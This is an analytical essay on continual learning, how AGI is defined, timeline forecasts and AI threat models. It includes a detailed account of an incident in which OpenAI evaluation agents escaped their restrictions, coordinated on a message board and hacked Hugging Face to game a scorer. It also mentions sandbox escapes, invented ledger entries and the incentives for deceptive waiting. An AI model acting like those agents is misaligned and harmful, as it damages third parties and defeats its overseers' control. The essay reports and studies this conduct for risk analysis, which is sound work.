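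Some knowledge is too local for the developer to include and too rich to write down. Examples may include how a macrophage looks on one lab's slides, or a sense of which of a firm's customers will pay late. A company could capture such knowledge by having a copy of the model trained on its own work. Greenblatt thinks simple fine-tuning with some reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcasting problem, and that nobody had yet made this into an easy-to-use product. In the same comments, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, describes how developers might add a fine-tuning run every week, and eventually every day, using more and more data from real jobs. Fine-tuning at that pace is hard to tell apart from continual learning, as with Cursor's Tab model.

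### Is outsourced learning a defect?

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, regard the same division of labour as the central weakness of current AI. They write that deployed models learn "essentially *nothing*" and that the learning is outsourced to human experts. Engineers collect and clean the data, choose what the model should optimise, and set the order and timing of each kind of training, such as pre-training and then post-training for a language model. A toddler with a new toy can try it out, watch another child, listen to an adult or imagine what it might do, and switch between these whenever one stops being useful.

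They argue that more training data can't remove the problem. The real world has an endless supply of rare cases and keeps changing, so a system will always meet something its training didn't cover. Engineers can adapt a model to new surroundings, but this takes considerable effort and may not work.

Their alternative has three parts. System A learns by observing, System B learns by acting, and System M controls which of them learns and from what. System M would monitor signals such as uncertainty and prediction errors, then connect or disconnect the other parts. If the system kept failing to predict what a toy would do, for instance, System M could have it experiment with the toy. Dupoux and colleagues call this a blueprint that needs substantial further work, so it isn't yet evidence that such a system would do any job better. They also propose fixing System M's own rules in advance, as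 they think evolution has done in animals, so even their autonomous learner would have a central part that doesn't change.

Drexler mostly agrees with Dupoux and colleagues about the facts, since both describe a process outside the model that does the learning. Drexler considers this a sensible way to organise AI, while Dupoux and colleagues think a reliable system has to do the learning itself. Drexler seems right about a translation service, because the language changes slowly enough for the developer to keep up. But a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen can't wait for next month's release when a pan is about to boil over. It has to adapt at once, though perhaps only within its context window. Astra learned new games quickly with fixed weights, so the claim that deployed models learn nothing is too strong for systems with memory.

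### AI research as the test case

Developers outsource learning to AI researchers and engineers. If AI systems could do their work, the development process as a whole would learn without people, even though each released model stayed fixed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks this will probably happen within a few years. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he describes a system that could build its own successor and says that what follows would be nearly impossible to forecast.

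Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* explains how developers might get round the shortage of data about jobs. They would first use AI to automate AI research inside a data centre, until it far exceeded human researchers. That AI would then invent an algorithm that learns from very few examples, so nobody would have to collect millions of records of every job. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's basic ability to learn could discover how to build that ability, when people have been trying for most of a century.

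But an inventor doesn't need the invention's abilities. Engineers who multiply slowly can design a fast calculator. Patel's doubt is more reasonable if research itself requires learning on the job, and it may well. Researchers spend months on ideas that fail and gradually get a sense of which ones are worth trying, and Epoch AI considers continual learning crucial for developing such intuitions. But AI research meets Patel's condition for advance training better than most jobs do. A thousand copies of a model can run the same small experiment in a data centre and compare scores, although they can't do this with a training run that takes months. Greenblatt expects developers to fully automate AI research before models can match the best people at learning from limited experience on the job.

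OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. People still set the research priorities. OpenAI made the measurements itself. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention. If that applies to the 35% of such tasks that OpenAI's agents completed, they completed fewer than 18% without help.

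Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", with people supervising. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to the company's September post on measuring the pace of AI development. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so an independent check would be valuable. The company also released several new models during those six months, so the rise could have happened without any model learning on the job. That fits Drexler's picture, in which development produces the skills and the released system applies them. Better tools and notes, or staff learning to hand over more work, may also explain part of the rise.

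Independent evidence is less favourable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. This is a better test of research quality than either company's index because the judges knew the questions well and didn't work for the company that made the model. However, two papers are a very small sample.

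The inability to learn on the job might explain some of these failures. OpenAI's agents did much worse at writing code for the company's own inference software than at monitoring training runs, and experience gives an employee the greatest advantage over a newcomer when the software is private. But the code may also be harder to write. In the case studies, the agents could build what the research needed but didn't produce findings that the authors accepted, which looks more like poor scientific judgement than poor memory. METR's staff likewise found no use for the evaluations models designed.

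Good researchers acquire much of their judgement from years of failed projects, so judgement is hard to separate from learning. A developer might be able to train a model in this judgement before release, using records of other people's failures, or the model might have to acquire it by failing. Researchers could test this by taking an agent whose first result the authors had rejected and giving three copies of it a new question in the same field. The first copy would be given the authors' reasons for the rejection, the second would not, and the third would have its weights retrained on those reasons before it started. If the authors still rejected all three results, the agents would be missing something that feedback on one project can't teach.

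## How much does the definition change the expected date of AGI?

Published dates for AGI range from 2023, when Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that it was already here, to the 2050s. The dates vary partly because people define AGI differently and partly because they disagree about how fast AI is improving. Forecasting questions with written criteria help separate these two causes, and they show whether a system would have to learn on the job or finish a long project to count as AGI.

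### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website that combines predictions from many forecasters. More than 1,800 forecasters have answered each of its two main AGI questions. In late October 2026, the median predicted date was 3 September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and 8 November 2030 for the first "general" one.

Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an early version of the weak question, sets four conditions for a single unified system:

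- It passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, from an old contest for chatbots.
- It scores at least 90% on Winograd schemas. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, the reader has to work out what "it" is.
- It matches the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
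- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explores all 24 rooms, using less than 100 hours of play.

Only the last condition tests learning directly, although the limit on SAT exams also stops a developer from training the system heavily on past papers. The system could do all this learning before release, so a model that learns nothing afterwards could still meet all four conditions, none of which involves a long project.

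The general question has harder criteria. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges ask difficult questions and can send images and audio. It must also assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, average 90% on a large set of exam questions in many subjects, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems.

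A judge could test learning within a session by teaching the system an invented game in the first hour of the conversation and playing it in the second. The system could still pass if it forgot the game afterwards. Building the model car might take a person days, but the instructions already contain the plan.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* calls this definition both too strict and too lenient. Robotics lags behind other kinds of AI, so a system that could do every office job might fail the car task. But a system could also pass without being able to do most remote jobs, because no condition tests long-horizon agency or the ability to come up with new scientific ideas. This criticism seems right. The bookkeeper's year of accounts would be a better test of general ability at work than anything on either list.

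Some forecasters share the second worry. The Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gives the example of a rigid model that meets the criteria but can't create new capabilities for itself. Traders give a 76% chance that the Metaculus question is too weak, though the market is tiny and its creator will decide the answer by personal judgement.

The same community answers both Metaculus questions, so most of the three-year gap between the medians probably reflects the difference in criteria. The gap was larger in October 2025, when the page for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) showed medians of 17 October 2027 for weakly general AI and June 2033 for general AI. A year later, the weak median had moved by only six weeks, while the general median had become more than two and a half years earlier. The criteria stayed the same, so the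 change in the general median reflects new beliefs about AI.

Both dates depend on more than what AI systems can do. The weak question resolves when someone demonstrates a system that meets the conditions or a developer credibly says that its system meets them. Models that win gold medals at mathematical olympiads should be able to pass a school exam easily, so the date may depend on whether anyone runs the remaining tests.

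### Forecasts about whole jobs

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much more demanding definition. To count as AGI, a system must be commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

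The institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047.

News reports that quote "2050" often omit that the date assumes AGI arrives before 2100. An 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and a 25% chance of it by 2039 if it does arrive before 2100, give an overall chance of about 20% by 2039. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, around 2057 if the conditional chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because medians from different answers don't combine exactly.

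The definition has no explicit learning requirement, but the 90th-percentile professional it refers to has usually had years of learning. Allowing the system to fail at 10% of tasks helps a fixed model a great deal. In the earlier invented example of jobs with 20 tasks each, a fixed model could do every task in only 36% of jobs, but at least 18 of the 20 in about 92% of them. If any of the remaining 8% were whole occupations, the model would still not meet the institute's definition, which covers every occupation.

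The limit on cost could also matter. Keeping six months of a worker's text loaded around the clock would cost over $1,100 a day, by the earlier estimate. If a human bookkeeper costs $200 a day, the limit is $1,000, so a system that used this method to do one bookkeeper's work would cost too much to qualify. A system that searched short notes instead could easily stay under the limit.

### Forecasts about automating AI research

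The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, divides the path to AGI into milestones. An Automated Coder is good enough at coding that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough at research that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is what the group means by "AGI" in its charts.

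In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. In August the group added a new method, based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. The method assumes that the gain from AI, meaning uplift minus one, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone:

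months to go = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21

That points to about May 2028. The formula has no separate term for continual learning. If some programming tasks need learning that models can't do, the uplift could level off before it reaches 20. In the group's fuller model, the uplift instead doubles faster over time. The group assumes in that model that AI will eventually do all coding tasks, because they find the alternative unrealistic. Readers who think AI can't do some jobs without continual learning have reason to question this assumption.

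The forecasts moved sharply in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times also plausible, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the speed-up. All the forecasters in the group now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

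METR's estimate is strong evidence in one respect, because METR is an outside group that had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. But few people can check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted a lot of the report, as co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledges in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He adds that, according to METR, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

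| Milestone | Does it test learning? | Does it test long projects? | Latest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI, Metaculus | One game and a limit on practice exams, but learning can finish before release | No | Median September 2027 |
| First general AI system, Metaculus | At most within a session | No | Median November 2030 |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | In practice, where a job depends on experience | In practice, as part of many jobs | Expert median 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
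| Automated Coder, AI Futures Project | In practice, if coding at the company depends on it | In practice, because software projects are long | April medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030, which the November update makes look late |
| Superhuman AI Researcher, AI Futures Project | In practice, if research depends on it | In practice | Probably in 2027 |
| TED-AI, AI Futures Project | Yes, if learning a new job is a cognitive task | Yes, if running a long project is one too | 35–65% before 2028 |

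### Same milestone, different dates

The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI and the AI Futures Project's TED-AI are similar milestones. If anything, TED-AI is harder, because it has to match top experts, not just the 90th percentile. Yet the AI Futures Project expects its milestone about two decades sooner, although a harder milestone should arrive later. The institute's conditions on cost, commercial release and agreement among panelists add some delay, but hardly twenty years.

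The timing of the forecasts explains a little more, because the institute's survey ended six months before METR's report on Anthropic. The median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tasks to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos, already close to the year-end forecast. This is a reason to think the panel's near-term forecasts were too slow, though a model can do well on METR's tasks and still be far from doing every office job.

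People also disagree when they use the same milestone. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts most of the new evidence but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility. Naam is much more sceptical. By his figures, OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own staff's work grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's chart would predict. He and the AI Futures Project both care about what AI can do in real research but disagree about which data show it, so a better definition of AGI wouldn't narrow their disagreement.

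Comparing one person's forecasts over time can also be misleading. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* warns that individuals often use different definitions at different times. A forecaster who said 2035 one year and 2029 the next may have seen faster progress, or may have switched to a definition of AGI that is easier to meet.

### Claims that the date has passed

Under a lenient enough definition, AGI has already been reached. Chen and colleagues argued this in *Nature*, and Lambert also believes AGI already exists. After GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, the Spanish newspaper Expansión ran the headline "AGI has arrived", although it also reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagreed. ARC Prize had just measured a near-perfect score for Astra with OpenAI's tools on ARC-AGI-3, but it declined to call the model AGI.

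Much of this argument is about what "AGI" means. Someone can accept Astra's score and still deny that Astra is AGI, because short games don't test whether a system can keep a company's accounts for a year. Marcus also makes a factual claim, since he thinks current models lack flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. Astra's results on unfamiliar games are evidence against that claim, at least for small worlds with fixed rules.

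Metaculus forecasters weren't persuaded that Astra had settled even the weak question. More than seven weeks after its release, their median forecast was still in 2027. The lower end of their range was 23 September 2026, which had already passed. That date could still be correct, because the question resolves to the day a developer first publicly describes a qualifying system, even if the judges recognise it later.

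### When might continual learning arrive?

A few people have forecast continual learning itself. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices by email, as well as a competent manager could in a week. He gave the same odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. He thus expected week-long projects four years before human-like learning. Mowshowitz lists Patel among the people who revised their timelines in November 2026, so these may no longer be his dates.

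Kokotajlo, replying to Patel, roughly agreed about taxes but gave a 50% chance of human-like learning by the end of 2028. He expected automated coding to speed up the search for new algorithms, so that an advance that would otherwise take until 2032 might come within months. Greenblatt's reply suggests why it may be hard to say when continual learning has arrived. He thinks models learn less well than people mainly because they are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt. Models already have both abilities to some degree, and both are improving. Patel likewise expected companies to release a flawed early version of continual learning long before a model learned like a person.

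Researchers at Anthropic sounded more confident. Transformer quotes Dario Amodei as saying in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that somebody would solve it in 2026 "in a satisfying way".

With only weeks of 2026 left, the public evidence is mostly against Douglas. Lawfare knew of no released general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use, and the systems in *Continual Learning Bench*, which learn by keeping text, gained only modestly from experience. Those tests used models older than Astra, and a lab may have something better that it hasn't released. Douglas could also cite Astra's success at learning new games when its harness preserves enough context. But Patel meant learning a job, which is different from learning a game in one session, and "satisfying" is too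 vague to settle whether the prediction has come true. If it requires a general assistant that gets better at a particular job over months, as a new employee does, nobody has publicly shown that it has been met.

### How much the answer is worth

A small calculation shows how much a forecast depends on whether continual learning is necessary. These inputs are invented. For some future year, suppose there is:

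- a 60% chance that AGI, under a performance definition, needs continual learning in practice (N)
- a 30% chance that somebody has solved continual learning by then (S)
- a 50% chance that everything else AGI needs is ready by then (R)

AGI arrives by that year if everything else is ready and continual learning is either unnecessary or solved. If the three are independent, meaning that the truth about one gives no information about the others, the chance is:

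R × [(1 − N) + N × S] = 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.29

If researchers then proved that continual learning was unnecessary, N would drop to zero and the chance would rise from 29% to 50%. If they proved that it was necessary, the chance would fall to 15%.

Independence is a doubtful assumption. The same researchers, chips and money drive progress on continual learning and on everything else, and Kokotajlo's argument is that automated coding would speed up both. If so, continual learning is more likely to be solved in the cases where everything else is ready. The overall chance of solving it can stay at 30% while the chance in those cases changes:

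| Chance that continual learning is solved if everything else is ready | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|
| 0% (solved only when something else is missing) | 20% |
| 30% (independent) | 29% |
| 50% | 35% |
| 60% (solved only when everything else is ready) | 38% |

With the strongest link, proof that continual learning is unnecessary would raise the chance by 12 percentage points instead of 21. People who expect AI to automate AI research should therefore care less about whether continual learning is necessary, because they expect the labs to solve it at about the same time as everything else.

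N might depend on the other inputs too. A model that meets every other requirement may also be good at writing and using notes, which would reduce the need to change its weights. If the chance that continual learning is needed is only 40% in those cases, and S is still 30%, the chance of AGI rises from 29% to 36%.

A definition can change the forecast for AGI without changing which machines people expect. Suppose two people accept all the original numbers, but one uses an ability definition that requires continual learning. That person has to set N to 100% and gets 15%, while the other gets 29%. They disagree only about which machines to call AGI. If an experiment showed that fixed models could do all the work, the 29% forecast would rise to 50% and the 15% forecast would stay the same, but both people should then expect the economic effects of such machines sooner.

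## Which dangers remain if continual learning is unnecessary?

If models that don't learn after release can do all the work that a definition of AGI names, they can also do the harm that the work makes possible. Anyone who expected to be safe until a lab solved continual learning would then face some dangers sooner than planned. Dangers that depend on learning after release would not arrive any sooner. Telling the two kinds apart requires checking the assumptions about the system in each threat model, or account of how AI could cause harm.

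Writing in *Science* in 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues warned of large-scale social harms, malicious uses and an irreversible loss of human control. They link these risks to growing capabilities and autonomy, and a system can be highly capable and autonomous while its weights stay fixed. Here, "learning" means changes to the weights after release, so a system that only keeps notes doesn't learn.

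| Danger | Does it need learning? | Does it need long-horizon planning? |
|---|---|---|
| People misusing AI | No | No, because the user can do the planning |
| Accidents by autonomous agents | No | No, though longer tasks leave more room for them |
| Automated AI research that runs out of control | Not if notes and new models are enough | Yes, but people or several systems can share the planning |
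| Systems that seek power over people | No | They must plan, and longer plans make the danger worse |
| Sudden superintelligence from pooled experience | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Open-ended learners that drift away from human values | Yes | Probably, if they are to develop whole new fields |

### Harm without learning or long plans

Misuse requires the least capability from the system, because a person supplies the goal. A fraudster who wants a company to pay a false invoice can choose the target, identify its suppliers and decide when to send the letter. The model only has to write a convincing letter, which takes a minute. The fraudster can put any information the model needs about the company in its context window.

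Fixed weights don't reduce the risk of misuse over time either. Anyone with a copy of a model's published weights can keep using them, and a better harness can make the same weights more capable, as GPT-6 Astra's scores on unfamiliar games showed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) warns that the company's models can now find and exploit security weaknesses across several computer systems if safeguards are inadequate. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to catch up soon.

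An AI system can cause an accident without continual learning or long-horizon planning if it acts by itself, has access to something valuable and makes a mistake. Suppose the AI bookkeeper has to make two totals match by the end of the day, but they can't match because a bank record is missing. If training rewarded it for matching totals, it may invent an entry. It could do this without planning past that afternoon or learning anything after its release. Such accidents already happen. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens of incidents involving agents across all the major AI companies. Anthropic has also reported agents that escaped their sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) to cheat on tasks.

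Being unable to learn can make accidents worse. An employee caught inventing an entry will probably not do it again, but a fixed model and every copy of it may do it again unless somebody changes the model's notes or harness.

Automated AI research is harder to classify. Research projects take months and build on earlier results, so they require planning and memory. But these can be spread across people, notes and newly trained models, so no released model has to change its own weights. If Greenblatt is right that developers will automate AI research before models can learn on the job as well as the best people do, this danger will arrive before the dangers that require continual learning.

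### What a power-seeking system needs

The worry about loss of control is that a capable system might pursue goals its developers didn't intend and resist their attempts to stop it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out the argument in detail. Power is useful for almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goals has a reason to gain power and keep it. His argument concerns systems with three properties:

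- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, engineering, political strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: that model is good enough to predict what would follow from gaining or losing power over people. It could say what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, about as well as a person could.

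Carlsmith argues that such systems may become possible by 2070, that people will have strong incentives to build them, and that making them safe will be much harder than making them attractive enough to use. Some would then seek power in ways that cause enormous damage, and people might permanently lose control of their future. In April 2021 he put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%.

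Learning after release is not among the three properties, and Carlsmith explicitly doesn't assume that a system can modify itself or learn while in use. Strategic awareness doesn't require such learning, because a model can get a detailed picture of the world from its training text. Carlsmith points out that training on large amounts of internet text makes it hard to keep a system from learning about its own situation.

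Learning could still add to the risk. A machine that learns to break into bank accounts has options it didn't have before, just as a person would. He therefore thinks it is easier to stop a system from gaining dangerous abilities if its weights stay fixed. He also suggests that the cheapest way to automate many jobs may be to build a system that can learn new tasks from very little data, which could be one reason why companies build risky systems. His argument doesn't depend on learning, though.

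Planning, on the other hand, is essential to the argument. A model that writes an excellent business plan when asked counts as a planner in Carlsmith's sense only if it chooses what to write in order to achieve some objective. But the objective needn't be long-term, and the system needn't have any goals when it has no task, so even a system that can only answer questions could qualify.

The length of the plan affects how much reason a system has to deceive people. Suppose a system could gain 1 unit of whatever it is after by misbehaving today, or 10 units by behaving well for d days and misbehaving afterwards. If it values each day at a fraction δ of the day before, waiting is worthwhile when:

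10 × δᵈ > 1

A system that values each day half as much as the previous one would wait at most three days. A system that values each day 99% as much as the previous one would wait up to 229 days, long enough to pass many tests and earn a lot of trust. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Carlsmith thinks giving systems only short-term objectives might well help.

He doesn't want to rely on it, though. Companies have long-term goals and will want machines to pursue them, and training on tasks with many steps may produce long-term objectives even if the developer doesn't want them. A very capable system could also do a lot of harm in a short time.

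Carlsmith is also cautious about the planning condition. He notes that people have often been wrong to claim that AI would need some ability because humans use it for the same task. He would be substantially comforted if ordinary systems could do the valuable work without planning strategically. The same caution applies to claims that a machine must learn as an employee does. But a world without continual learning would offer less comfort, because continual learning isn't one of his conditions.

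### A ban on long-term planners

Some researchers want the law to target planning directly. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that agents which plan over the long term, not only those trained by reinforcement learning, have an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control. They think tests are unlikely to reveal this tendency in sufficiently capable agents, so they propose that governments ban developers from building such agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

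Cohen and colleagues' summary of the proposal names capability and long-term planning as the conditions and doesn't mention learning after release. The ban would therefore seem to cover a fixed model that planned well enough over a long enough period, but not a system that learned every day and only planned less than a day ahead.

Their focus is narrower than Carlsmith's, because his argument also covers systems with short-term objectives. Regulators would still have to decide how long "long-term" is and what has to do the planning. Suppose the ban covered plans longer than a month. The bookkeeper's software opens a new session every morning, so no session lasts more than a day, but the notes file might contain a plan for the whole year. A regulator who looked only at what the model does in a single session would miss that plan. *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences*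 (2025) proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they take on their own, which might cover the bookkeeper if regulators counted the daily sessions as one sequence.

### Many short steps

A group of systems can pursue a long-term goal even if none of them does so individually. Carlsmith gives the example of automating a chief executive's strategic planning with several simpler systems. One proposes plans, another predicts how each plan would affect the company's long-term earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider it legal and ethical, and a fourth splits the chosen plan into tasks. None of these systems aims to increase long-term earnings, but the combination does, and Carlsmith counts it as a planner.

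This arrangement has a safety advantage because people can take over some of its parts. For example, a human panel could approve each plan, replacing the system that predicts the panel's verdict. But Carlsmith expects companies to feel pressure to remove people from the process as the people become its slowest part.

Large numbers can also make up for short individual runs, provided that the agents share what they find. Suppose a task requires k separate discoveries, and each agent has a chance p of making any one of them. The chances of success are:

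- one agent alone: pᵏ
- n agents that share everything: (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)ᵏ

If a task requires four discoveries and an agent has a 0.5% chance of making each one, a single agent has about one chance in 1.6 billion of succeeding. If 1,200 agents work in isolation, the chance that any of them succeeds is still only about one in 1.3 million. If they share their discoveries, it is about 99%. That last figure is too optimistic for real systems, because the formula treats the agents' failures as independent, and copies of the same model tend to get stuck in the same places. But the improvement from sharing comes entirely from communication, and no agent has to change its weights or work for longer.

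### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 accidentally tested this idea. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability and had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. The agents got around both restrictions, set up a shared message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it could redact non-public information. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Most ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. Redwood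 Research estimates that the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for about 5% of the activity.

The agents were trying to pass their test. OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Many agents concluded that their tasks were impossible and looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

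The agents divided the work much as a human organisation would. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and some recipients passed parts of theirs on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work from this coordinator, directly or through others. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would be useful to the rest. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

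This is good evidence that many agents can replace one long planner, although the investigators couldn't test their judgement against a comparable agent working alone. The group also had weaknesses that a single planner might not have had, such as agents interfering with one another's work. The runs of all the attack's main coordinators had ended by the morning of 12 July. Activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply, partly for that reason and partly because the attack hadn't revealed anything useful about the scorer.

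The plan was also bad. The agents believed that the scorer would check how they had found each answer, but OpenAI says that its version didn't. Many agents had already found answers days earlier that the scorer would have accepted, so the attack didn't improve their scores. It still damaged Hugging Face, which shows that a system can be dangerous even if it plans badly, as long as it is capable enough and keeps going.

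In some respects the incident resembles the power-seeking that worries Carlsmith. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might be useful to the group. But this fell far short of an attempt to take control from humanity. The agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that its products normally have. In its preliminary experiments, restoring the instructions and harness from one of those products made attempts to break into outside infrastructure more than a hundred times rarer. That is the company's own measurement, and it again suggests that danger depends on the rest of the system as well as the weights.

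OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity, agrees in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and adds that it might be the last one we get.

### Did the models learn during the attack?

The weights of the agents that attacked Hugging Face probably didn't change during the attack. OpenAI describes the July runs as evaluations, which normally test a model without training it. OpenAI stopped all training of the internal model only on 25 July, nearly two weeks after the attack, so it may have been training other copies until then. That would still be different from the attacking agents updating their own weights.

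The weights had certainly changed before July. During training in May and June, agents found that they could use a shared service as a message board to leave notes for one another, and some found ways to reach the internet. OpenAI says training then reinforced this kind of improvised communication and rewarded agents for probing systems they weren't supposed to touch. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the message board. Within days, agents running the model had found a different way to create one. The tendency to build such a board was presumably in the weights, so erasing the notes didn't remove it.

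The agents' discoveries in July, by contrast, spread through messages and files, which could outlast the agents that wrote them. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own systems. The two models had different weights, so the knowledge could only have passed through the files.

By the broad definition of continual learning, the group of agents learned during the attack, although the model probably did not, just as the bookkeeper's system learns while its model stays fixed. If only changes to the weights count as learning, a serious accident probably happened without any. But if shared notes count too, the kind of learning this accident required already exists.

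Persistence over long tasks also mattered. OpenAI blames it in combination with impossible tasks and messages that drew agents away from their original goals. Agents that did more reasoning were more likely to join the message board. But the main attack took only a few days, so it did not require planning over months.

### Copies that pool what they learn

If AI systems remained unable to learn continually, the most dramatic route to superintelligence would be much less likely. Patel imagines copies of an AI working across the economy, each learning its job as a person does. Unlike people, the copies could combine what they learned, so a single AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. He thinks it might quickly become superintelligent without further improvement in its algorithms.

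This idea is appealing because many copies could gain experience quickly. If 10,000 copies each work for one day and pool the results, they gain 10,000 days of experience. At 250 working days a year, that is 40 years, or a whole career.

In his reply to Patel, Greenblatt estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. In 2025 he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ operations soon, enough for about 3,300 lifetimes. If a machine could learn as efficiently as the best people, using about as much computing power as a brain, he thinks vastly superhuman AI would follow almost at once. But if learning from little data takes a lot of computing power, he thinks the change could be much slower.

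A fixed model can't pool experience in this way, but weaker forms of pooling would still be possible. A developer can collect records from many customers and train its next model on them, as Cursor does for its Tab model, though it needs the customers' permission, and updates to a general model take longer to produce. Copies can also share notes. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents quickly used one another's discoveries. Notes work well for discoveries that fit in a message, but Patel doesn't think they are enough, because a skill like playing the saxophone is hard to pass on that way.

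All this assumes that continual learning never arrives, but developers might build it even if AGI doesn't require it, because it makes their products better. If fixed models reached AGI in 2029 and a lab solved continual learning in 2031, Patel's scenario would only be delayed by two years, and the AGI systems might help to bring it about. In the essay where Patel gave even odds of human-like learning by 2032, he wrote that it still made sense to prepare for misaligned superintelligence in 2028.

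### Systems that outgrow their training

Byrnes believes the most serious danger comes from systems that can keep learning without limit and develop new fields of knowledge by themselves. He argues that the methods developers use to make today's models behave well would stop working on such systems.

One of those methods is character training, which teaches a model to act like the honest and helpful assistant in a written description. Byrnes thinks it works because models imitate human writing, in which people who say they will be honest usually are. If everybody who wrote "I'm going to be honest" had then lied, the same training would produce a model that lies. The more a model's weights change from those it learned from human text, the less reason there is to expect character training to work.

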